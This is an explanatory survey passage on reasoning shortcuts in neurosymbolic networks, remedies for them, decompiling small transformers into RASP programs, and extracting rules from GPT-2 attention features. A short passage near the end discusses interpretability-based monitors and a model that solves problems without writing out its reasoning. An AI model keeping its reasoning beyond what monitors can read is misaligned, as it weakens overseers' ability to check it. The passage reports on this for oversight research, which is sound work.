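To count the shortcuts, let g be the true list of concept values, α(g) the list that the network predicts, and β(g) the label that the rules derive from g. The predicted labels are correct if β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data. The number of shortcuts is the number of functions α that satisfy this condition, minus one for the correct function, α(g) = g.

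In the XOR task, a network that processes both bits together can map 00 and 11 each to either 00 or 11 without changing y, and likewise for 01 and 10. This gives 2⁴ = 16 functions, of which one is intended and 15 are shortcuts. If the network has to process each bit separately, the only shortcut left is to invert both. For the car, three of the four combinations of red light and pedestrian mean "stop", and the network can map each of them to any of the three, which gives 3³ − 1 = 26 shortcuts.

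### When there are no shortcuts

The simplest safe case is a rule in which only one list of concepts can produce each label. For two bits a and b, the rule y = 2a + b is safe because each of the four combinations gives a different label.

A weaker condition is enough if the network reads each part of the input separately and with the same weights, a result the survey credits to Wang and colleagues (2023). Inputs that repeat a single concept must have a different label for each concept. Adding two digits satisfies this condition. Two 3s must add up to 6, so a network that reads all 3s alike can only read them as 3. The XOR of three bits also satisfies it, since 000 gives 0 and 111 gives 1, but the XOR of two bits does not, since 00 and 11 both give 0. The argument only works if such repeated inputs occur in the training data.

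The count covers only consistent misreadings, but a network can also mix several. The survey gives a theorem for this case. Any network with the best possible training score reads all the concepts correctly if the count is zero and if mixing two readings that lead to different labels always lowers the system's confidence in its label. Probabilistic systems such as DeepProbLog meet the second condition.

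Checking a task for shortcuts can be slow. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, proved that deciding whether a task has none is co-NP-complete, as is checking a rule for a ReLU network. They also studied a simpler test, which checks whether swapping two concept values in an acceptable reading gives another acceptable reading. If it does, the task has a shortcut, but a task can still have one when no such swap works.

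### Correct answers from wrong concepts

Trained networks often learn shortcuts when they can. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) trained networks on the XOR of three bits and on sums of two MNIST digits, with every combination in the training data. They kept 30 networks per method that predicted the labels almost perfectly. All of the XOR networks had learned a shortcut, even though they received the bits themselves rather than images, and 83–100% of the addition networks had too, depending on the method. None of the networks learned a shortcut when they had to read each bit or digit separately.

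Reading each digit separately does not rule out shortcuts if the training data leave out some combinations. If the data contain only 4 + 5 = 9 and 2 + 3 = 5, there are ten ways to read the first pair and six ways to read the second. That makes 60 readings that give the correct sums, and 59 of them are shortcuts. One shortcut reads 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 4, 1, 3 and 6. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 3 + 5 = 8 removes all the shortcuts, because 5 + 5 = 10 fixes the reading of 5 and the other sums then fix 4, 3 and 2.

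In a larger test of this kind, the training data contained 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with only even digits and eight with only odd ones. With semantic loss, the network had an F1 score of 99.3 on the sums and 0.2 on the digits, on a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Guessing would get about a tenth of the digits right, so the network must have misread them systematically. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* reports a similar test from 2025, in which a network got 97.4% of the sums and 0.3% of the digits right. On pairs of digits not in the training data, it got only 0.05% of the sums right.

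The driving experiment used dashcam images from the BDD-OIA dataset. DeepProbLog used 21 concepts and a set of traffic rules to predict which of four actions, such as stopping or turning left, were possible.

| Training | F1, actions | F1, concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for actions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Labels for actions and concepts | 68.2 | 60.5 |

A low concept score alone doesn't prove that the system used a shortcut, because street scenes are hard to interpret. But training with concept labels raised this score by 21 points and slightly lowered the action score. Without the labels, the system had therefore learned concepts that predicted actions slightly better but described the scene less accurately.

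### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to label concepts as well as final answers, but this takes a lot of human work. In the worst case, people have to label every combination of concepts, because a flexible network can learn the labelled combinations and misread the rest. Labelling only some concepts may not help much. In the test with even and odd digits, Marconato and colleagues labelled all the 4s and 9s. The table shows the F1 score for digits under three of the training methods described earlier.

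| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Labels for 4s and 9s | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

Reconstruction adds a second network that redraws the image from the concepts and some information about handwriting style. This penalises the first network for assigning the same concept to two different digits, but not for any assignment that keeps them distinct. In the XOR task with both bits classified together, it would reduce the 15 shortcuts to three. It also increases the computation needed for training and is impractical for street scenes, where the second network would have to redraw pedestrians and their background. The entropy remedy rewards the network for using all the concepts about equally often. It takes little computation,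 but does not guarantee that the concepts are the right ones.

A few labels are more useful as reference points. In *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025), the network converts each image into a list of numbers and compares it with the average list for each concept's labelled examples. With one labelled image per digit, this raised the share of digits read correctly from 3–13% to 95–98%. Ordinary networks pretrained on the same images and more than 150 altered copies reached 33–64%. On the driving data, however, 126 labelled images raised the F1 score for concepts only from 8 to 16.

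Training on several tasks at once can also remove shortcuts. With semantic loss, a network trained on the sums of three pairs of digits had an F1 score of 0.0 for the digits. Training on their products gave 76.1, and training on both gave 99.8. A sum and a product together determine two numbers, though not their order. The survey illustrates this with the pairs (4, 5) and (2, 3) and states that only the intended reading fits both tasks, but reading every 4 as 5 and every 5 as 4 also fits. Adding the pair (4, 2) would rule this out, because 4 is the only digit it shares with the first pair and 2 is the only digit it shares with the second. This remedy requires a second set of labels, and a second task that removes the remaining shortcuts may be hard to find.

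### Networks that report their uncertainty

If no practical remedy removes a shortcut, the network's probabilities can at least show which concepts it can't determine. For an image showing 1 and 0, the XOR rule allows the readings (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the network should give each a probability of one half. Most systems can't do this because they treat concepts as independent. If each bit has a probability of one half of being 1, then (1, 1) gets a probability of one quarter, although it contradicts the label. Training therefore favours giving one reading a high probability, even though that reading may be wrong.

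A method called BEARS trains 5 to 10 networks, encourages them to learn different shortcuts and averages their answers. The networks' answers differ on the concepts the rules leave open and match on the others. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (2025) uses a single network that fills in the concepts over several steps, so later concepts can depend on earlier ones.

On the even and odd digits, the average gap between DeepProbLog's confidence and its accuracy was 81 percentage points. BEARS reduced this gap to 29 points and the diffusion model to 3. But BEARS classified only 0.5% of the digits correctly, and the diffusion model 20%. These methods mainly show people which concepts to distrust, and which to label first if they can label a few.

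### Concepts from pretrained models

Several recent systems take their concepts from models pretrained on large collections of images and text. In *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (2025), a vision-language model identifies what is in the images, and a separate program does the reasoning. *NePTune* (2025) draws boxes around parts of an image, uses such a model to score how well a concept applies to them, and reasons with the scores. *Concept-RuleNet* (2025) extracts concepts from images and combines them into rules. *GRAIL*, by Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, uses a language model's approximate guidance to teach a game-playing system relations between objects. It reports that the learned concepts matched or outperformed handcrafted ones in three Atari games.

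The words in these systems get their meaning from pretraining, so what they refer to no longer depends on an ambiguous rule. The ambiguity can return if the system then adjusts its concepts using only the final labels. Pretrained models also misidentified basic visual concepts in 2025 studies cited by the survey. The survey also describes "symbol hallucinations", in which a language model generates both the concepts and the program for a task and gets accurate answers from concepts that don't match the input.

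Language models are also starting to write the rules. Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* that language models can often turn a written description into a usable formula. But the researchers supplied the name and meaning of every variable, partly because widely used open-weight models can struggle to identify symbols in data. Their results therefore don't show that language models can connect the symbols to images.

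### Do hidden units keep the meaning of inserted rules?

Rules written into a network's weights have an advantage over rules in the loss because training starts close to the intended reading. In KBANN, every inserted unit starts with its intended meaning, so training is unlikely to end at a distant reading, such as the inverted XOR. But the loss depends only on the network's final answer, so it doesn't correct a hidden unit whose meaning drifts while the answers stay right.

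Towell and Shavlik's extraction methods depend on the network's symbols rarely drifting from their intended meanings. In the trained networks they examined, they found that the meanings "usually are quite stable", but they cited a 1986 paper by Sutton as suggesting that this may not be true in general.

Inserted units may not keep their intended meaning, because gradient descent changes a unit's incoming weights in proportion to the weight of its outgoing link, other things being equal. An inserted unit has a heavy link to its conclusion, so training can change its incoming weights greatly. A stricter test of stability would be to label the intermediate concepts in a sample of inputs and compare each unit's output with these labels before and after training.

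### What a rule with the wrong names is worth

Wrong names are a problem only for rules about a network's internal symbols. TREPAN's decision trees avoid this problem because they refer directly to the inputs, whose meaning is known.

Suppose someone extracts the rule "stop if there is a red light" from the car that confuses pedestrians with red lights. The rule can be sound and have perfect fidelity, because both properties depend on whether the rule and the network give the same answers. It also correctly predicts when the car will stop, which may be all its users need. But when the car stops for a pedestrian, someone relying on the rule would wrongly conclude that it stopped for a red light.

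The rule becomes dangerous when someone edits or reuses it. In the survey's example, an ambulance may ignore red lights in an emergency if nobody is on the road. With the confused concepts, it would drive on when there are pedestrians. A formal proof that the vehicle always stops when its "pedestrian" unit is on wouldn't prevent this, because that unit may stay off when a pedestrian is there.

Renaming the symbols can repair some of these rules. For the network that inverts both bits, one labelled bit is enough to show that 0 and 1 are swapped. But if a network uses the same symbol for pedestrians and red lights, renaming that symbol can't distinguish them.

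If the network learns the rules as well as the concepts, both can be wrong. In another of the survey's examples, a network has to tell whether the sum of two digits is odd. It reads every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1, then subtracts the second reading from the first. This gives the right answer except when an even digit is followed by an odd one, where it gives −1 instead of 1. If the training data omit that case, subtraction fits them perfectly.

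## Can a trained transformer be turned into a program?

Most of the networks described so far have a fixed number of inputs, so a rule can name each input. A language model takes texts of any length, so a description of what it computes has to work for all of them, as a program does. Language models are transformers, and the exact match with Łukasiewicz logic doesn't cover transformers because they multiply activations by each other. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) rewrote small trained transformers as programs, then shortened the programs until people could read them.

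### How attention works

A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each position in the text. The list starts as the sum of two lists, one for the token and one for its position. Every layer adds its results to the list, so later layers can still use the results of earlier ones. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) compare the list to a shared memory in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*.

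Each layer has several attention heads and a small ordinary network called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron). The MLP processes each position separately, while the heads carry information between positions. A head multiplies each position's list by three tables of weights, which gives a query, a key and a value. To get the score of position s for position i, it multiplies the matching entries of i's query and s's key and adds up the products. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

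weight(i, s) = e^(score(i, s)) / Σ e^(score(i, s′)),

where the sum runs over position i and all earlier positions. The head's output at i is the average of the values, using these weights. Scores of 2, 0 and 0, for example, give weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11.

### RASP and Tracr

In 2021 Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. A RASP variable holds one value for each position in the input. For each position, "select" specifies a set of positions, and "aggregate" averages a variable over that set. Together, these two operations correspond to an attention head. Element-wise operations change the value at each position separately, as an MLP does.

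A program that finds the more common digit in a string of zeros and ones needs only a few lines. It selects all positions, averages the digits and checks whether the result is above ½. For 11010 the average is 3/5, so the answer is 1.

Tracr, which David Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, compiles RASP programs into transformer weights. It gives every variable its own part of the list of numbers, and turns selections and averages into attention heads, and element-wise operations into MLPs. It is a modern counterpart of Hölldobler and Kalinke's recipe for propositional rules. Several researchers have tried to recover the original programs from Tracr's networks, but success on these networks is weak evidence that the same methods would work on ordinary networks, whose weights come from training.

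### What the matching logics can express

In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that first-order logic with majority quantifiers can express everything a transformer computes, provided that the precision of the transformer's numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. This logic adds statements such as "most positions hold the token a" to the usual "for all" and "there is". The result sets an upper limit on what transformers can compute, but it doesn't show that they can learn everything the logic expresses.

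C-RASP, a RASP dialect that is also a weaker logic, is closer to what transformers learn in practice. Its basic statements compare counts of earlier positions, as in "there have been at least as many a's as b's". Unlike logic with majority quantifiers, C-RASP can't express parity, which is whether a string contains an even number of ones.

Several researchers have conjectured that a transformer trained on short inputs will also work on longer ones if the task has a short RASP program. They reason that a short program applies the same steps at every length. Checking whether trained transformers contain such programs requires extracting them. Existing translations into logic don't help much, because they usually produce one formula for each number in a transformer's lists, and a single number rarely means anything by itself.

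### An exact rewriting

Huang and colleagues therefore designed a dialect, D-RASP, that describes a transformer in terms of tokens and positions. A program starts with two variables, "token" and "pos". For every position, "token" holds a list with one entry per vocabulary item, in which the entry for the token at that position is 1 and all others are 0. The variable "pos" encodes the position number in the same way.

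At the first layer, a position's list of numbers is the sum of a token part and a position part. The query and the key therefore each have a token part and a position part, and multiplying them gives four terms, each with its own table: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. The token–token table has a row and a column for every vocabulary item, and each entry is the score for one token attending to another. The table's size doesn't depend on how many numbers the transformer keeps per position.

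An attention head then averages both starting variables. The average of "token" gives the share of attention that went to each vocabulary item, and the average of "pos" gives the share that went to each position. Both averages become new variables, which the next layer treats in the same way. The MLP is still a single function with unreadable inner workings at this stage.

Before each step, however, a transformer normalises the list of numbers at a position by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. The standard deviation depends on all the parts together, so the sum no longer splits into separate terms. Huang and colleagues prove that if the division can be replaced by multiplication with constants, the whole model can be written as a D-RASP program that gives exactly the same outputs. An earlier study found that fine-tuning can make trained language models meet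 this condition with little loss of performance.

D-RASP and C-RASP define exactly the same functions if the D-RASP programs don't use positions, round their results down to a fixed number of bits and have only logarithms of positive fractions (or minus infinity) in their tables. For example, if every a has a score of log 2 and every b has a score of 0, the a's together receive 2·#a / (2·#a + #b) of the attention, where # means "the number of". This share is at least ½ exactly when 2·#a ≥ #b, which C-RASP can express. Conversely, a D-RASP program can compare counts by computing an average and checking its sign. Rounding down preserves the sign because it never turns a tiny negative average into zero.

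### From 16 million lines to three

The exact program becomes far too long to read as layers are added. Each head creates a new version of every existing variable, and every pair of variables needs its own table. With four heads per layer and each MLP split by input, each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten and the number of tables by about a hundred. For a model that finds the most frequent token in a string, the program has 56 lines with one layer and 16,201,616 with four.

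The second half of the method removes whatever the model doesn't need:

1. **Pruning.** Every connection gets a gate that can replace its input with a constant. Training adjusts the gates so as to keep the output close to the original model's while closing as many as possible. The same training fits the constants for normalisation. To avoid writing out millions of lines, the researchers first prune whole groups and unfold only what remains.
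2. **Simplifying the MLPs.** They try to split each MLP into functions of one variable, then to replace these with standard operations. One such operation sets the largest entry of a list to 1 and the others to 0.
3. **Simplifying the tables.** They replace a table with a standard one, such as "same token" or "one position earlier", if the program still behaves like the model. Otherwise they look for a table with few non-zero entries, all whole numbers.

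The test of success is match accuracy, a strict kind of fidelity that counts an input as a match only if the program and the model give the same answer at every position where the model was trained to answer. Huang and colleagues produced programs of different lengths for each model and chose the shortest with a match accuracy of at least 90%. For the task of finding the most frequent token, pruning reduced both programs to the same three lines, which count how often each token occurs and output the most common one.

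A 90% match on random inputs doesn't show that a program is equivalent to the model, or even sound. But the program is more closely tied to the network's internals than a TREPAN decision tree is, because each of its steps comes from a part of the network, and closing the other gates has shown that those parts are enough.

### An extracted program

One model learned to copy a list in which no token occurs twice. Given 14, 23, 6, 9 and a separator, it has to write 14, 23, 6, 9 and an end marker. The extracted program works as follows:

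1. Every position selects the position just before it.
2. A new variable, a1, stores the token found there.
3. The current position selects the position whose a1 equals the current token.
4. A second variable, a2, stores the token at that position.
5. The program outputs a2.

If the model has just written 23, the program outputs 6, because in the original list 23 comes before the 6, so a1 is 23 at the position of the 6. A special case starts the copy with the first token after the separator, and a constant in the last step favours the end marker when there is nothing left to copy. All the tables in this program are standard.

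Researchers had already found this mechanism, called an induction head, in language models. The program also shows why repeated tokens cause trouble. In the list 14, 23, 14, 9, two positions come directly after a 14, so step 3 selects both and a2 becomes a mixture of 23 and 9.

Another program checks brackets nested at most four levels deep. This requires counting, but attention only produces averages. The program therefore uses the start marker's share of the text as a unit, since the marker always appears exactly once. After two opening brackets and one closing bracket, the opening share is 2/4, the closing share is 1/4, and the marker's share is 1/4. The program allows another opening bracket if the opening share minus the closing share is less than four times the marker's share. It allows a closing bracket if the opening share is larger than the closing share, and the end of the text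 if the two are equal. These are comparisons of counts, as in C-RASP.

### Which models became programs

Huang and colleagues trained the models on 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and addition, and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. Training inputs had up to 50 tokens, and test inputs had up to 150. The models had one, two or four layers, with up to four heads per layer, and represented each position with 16, 64 or 256 numbers. The table shows some of the models trained on the algorithmic tasks.

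| Task | Layers | Heads per layer | Accuracy, trained lengths | Accuracy, 101–150 tokens | Program found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent token | 4 | 4 | 100% | 99.7% | yes |
| Sorting | 1 | 1 | 97.8% | 100% | yes |
| Copying without repeats | 2 | 1 | 100% | 99.1% | yes |
| Copying without repeats | 4 | 4 | 100% | 0% | no |
| Parity | 4 | 4 | 93.9% | 63.2% | no |
| Binary addition | 4 | 2 | 50.0% | 0% | no |

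For eight of the algorithmic tasks, at least one model generalised to longer inputs, and the method found a program for each. The method failed on parity, addition and copying with repeats, where no model generalised. The two copying models in the table were equally accurate on the lengths they had trained on, but only the smaller one generalised, and the method turned only that one into a program.

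The pattern was weaker on the formal languages. Models generalised on 14 of the 17 languages, and the method found programs for nine of these. It found none for the three on which the models failed to generalise.

The results also depended on the random starting weights. Huang and colleagues trained ten models for each of the eight algorithmic tasks, identical except for the random seed. For finding the most frequent token, all ten models yielded the same program, although pruning had left seven different sets of connections. For copying lists in which single tokens can repeat but pairs of neighbouring tokens can't, seven of the ten models yielded programs, of which four were different from one another.

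### Does a failed extraction mean that there is no program?

Huang and colleagues attribute the failures to the transformers themselves, arguing that models that don't generalise probably contain no short program. Their results only partly support this.

In the main experiments, a program also had to match the model on lengths where the model fails. A model could run a simple program on short inputs but behave erratically on long ones, and the method would then reject the program. Huang and colleagues tested this on six models that were almost perfect on the trained lengths but failed on the longest inputs. When they required a match only up to 50 tokens, three could be turned into programs. For the other three, match accuracy stayed near zero.

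The five formal languages on which models generalised but extraction failed are stronger counterevidence. One is the language of brackets nested at most three deep. Its model has a single layer with one head and 16 numbers per position, and is 100% accurate at every tested length. The method found programs for depths 2, 4 and 12, so it would be surprising if depth 3 had no simple solution, and such a small network has little room for a complicated one. Extraction failed at the step that replaces normalisation with constants.

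Most models that didn't become programs failed at this step. Such a failure shows that the model depends on dividing by the standard deviation, a simple operation that D-RASP excludes. A language that included it might describe the same model briefly. However, the researchers also pruned these models with normalisation left intact, and most still needed a large share of their connections, which suggests that many of them really are complicated.

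The repeated runs weaken the contrast further. On a task that interleaves three majority questions, none of the ten models passed 90% on the longest inputs, but two became programs. For reversing a list, nine models became programs and eight generalised. All ten models for copying with unique pairs generalised, but three didn't become programs.

The 90% criterion imposes a sharp cutoff on what may be a gradual change. One copying model, saved partway through training, was right on 99.9% of inputs of trained length and 81% of the longest ones, but it had no extractable program, while the finished model did. The earlier version probably didn't work in a completely different way. A failed extraction therefore shows only that this method found no short D-RASP program, although a successful one is good evidence of a simple mechanism.

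### Rules for a real language model

These models each perform one task. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) tried to extract rules from GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They tried to describe only what makes individual features of its attention heads active, not the whole model.

A feature is a direction in a network's activations that ideally stands for one concept. Researchers find features by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Friedman and colleagues used one dictionary of 24,576 features for the inputs of the attention layers and another of 2,048 for the output of each head.

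They then calculated two kinds of scores from the weights. An input feature's value score measures how strongly it promotes a given output feature when a head attends to it. The attention score of two input features measures how strongly one at the current position draws attention to the other at an earlier position. If both scores are positive, they give a rule such as "if … then", which means the output feature is active at "then" if "if" came earlier. Friedman and colleagues call this a skip-gram rule, because any words may come between the two. There are about 600 million pairs, so they considered only 10,000 for each output feature and ranked these by score or by effect on sample texts.

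About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well. The descriptions were less accurate in later layers than in early ones, and needed more rules.

Two other kinds of behaviour don't fit such rules. One is what Friedman and colleagues call an absence rule. For example, one first-layer feature responds to "com" after "://", as at the end of a web address, unless "twitter" also appears. The head pays more attention to "twitter" than to "://", but "twitter" does not promote the feature, so it acts as a distractor. The researchers report in one place that over a quarter of first-layer features have a distractor and in another that over a third do, and they found that the share rises in later layers. Distractors appeared in 5–25% of the texts that matched a skip-gram rule. Adding a distractor to the start of a text made the feature less active, and adding more copies reduced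 its activity further.

Other features depend on how often a word occurs. For example, one tends to be more active when "games" occurs several times. Both problems arise because attention is a weighted average, so additional tokens can dilute or cancel the effect of earlier ones. Extra neighbours make rules unsound in graph networks in the same way.

The test was also lenient. It compared the texts that activated a feature most strongly with random texts on which the feature was inactive. Random texts rarely resemble the strong examples, so a rule that is much too broad can still score well, as Friedman and colleagues acknowledge. In later layers, the rules also refer to dictionary features, which may themselves be hard to interpret. The method leaves out the MLPs.

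### When do two models work the same way?

Different seeds can lead to different programs, and a 2025 experiment on XOR found that several formulas can fit the same network perfectly. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to determine whether two networks share an interpretation without first writing it down. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

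Nobody can list all the networks that implement an interpretation, so they generate samples. They first identify the parts of a network that don't affect its behaviour on the task, then change or remove some of these parts. Each resulting variant should still work in the same way. To compare networks A and B, they take two variants of each and ask two questions:

- Is the first variant of A at least as close to the other variant of A as to a variant of B?
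- Is the first variant of B at least as close to the other variant of B as to a variant of A?

Two networks are close if a linear transformation of one's activations approximates the other's. If A and B work in the same way, each of the two answers in a round should be "yes" about half the time, which averages one "yes" per round. If they work differently, both answers should always be "yes". The congruity score is 1 − |y − 1|, where y is the average number of "yes" answers per round, so it is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

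Sun and Toneva tested the score on networks whose programs they knew. They wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two rely on counting. They turned each program into a transformer and made 100 variants of each. Variants of the same program had high congruity with each other. Different sorting programs averaged 0.43 with each other, but only 0.01 with the counting programs.

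Sun and Toneva then tested language models on sentences such as "After Ana and Tom met, Tom handed the keys to", where the next word should be "Ana". Earlier studies had found that the GPT-2 and Pythia model families solve this task in different ways. The average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, for models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. Sun and Toneva don't know why some pairs from different families scored unexpectedly high.

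If a small model and a large one work the same way on a task, researchers could study the small one and apply the result to both. But to compare the models, they need to know which parts of each matter for the task, and finding these parts is a large share of the work. The congruity score can also be misleading. If variants of A are always closest to each other, while variants of B are always closer to A than to each other, each round gives exactly one "yes". The congruity is then 1, even though the two sets of variants are easy to tell apart.

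### The distance to large models

Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model has a simple RASP program, because its training data cover everything from grammar to world knowledge. They find it more plausible that language models contain small programs for particular tasks, as induction heads suggest, but they haven't tested this. Their method also assumes a way of representing positions that most language models no longer use.

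Size is another obstacle. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so by the same count as before, its unpruned program would have about 6 × 10³² lines. Its vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, compared with at most about 150 in the experiments. A single token–token table would therefore have 2.5 billion entries, about 20 times the model's number of parameters.

The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved away from seeking complete accounts of neural networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes DeepMind's shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand the networks' mechanisms fully. Lindsey writes that a complete account has proven difficult, while translating a model's internal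 activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already builds monitors on tools that do this, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Lindsey also points to a growing need for such tools, since the company's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. A description of what a model is representing at one moment is useful for monitoring this unwritten reasoning, but unlike a program, it doesn't specify what the model will do with other inputs.

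The usual explanation for the difficulty is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron helps represent several unrelated concepts. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues instead that the tangled neurons in a well-known early image classifier came mainly from flaws in its design. With ordinary improvements, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. The essay extends the claim to most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, but presents it as a working hypothesis.

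Even if this is right, a program made of readable parts can still be too long to read. D-RASP's starting variables are tokens and positions, which are easy to understand, but the program for the four-layer model had 16 million lines before pruning. It was that long because the parts could interact in so many ways. Pruning could remove almost all of these interactions because the model performed only one simple task.
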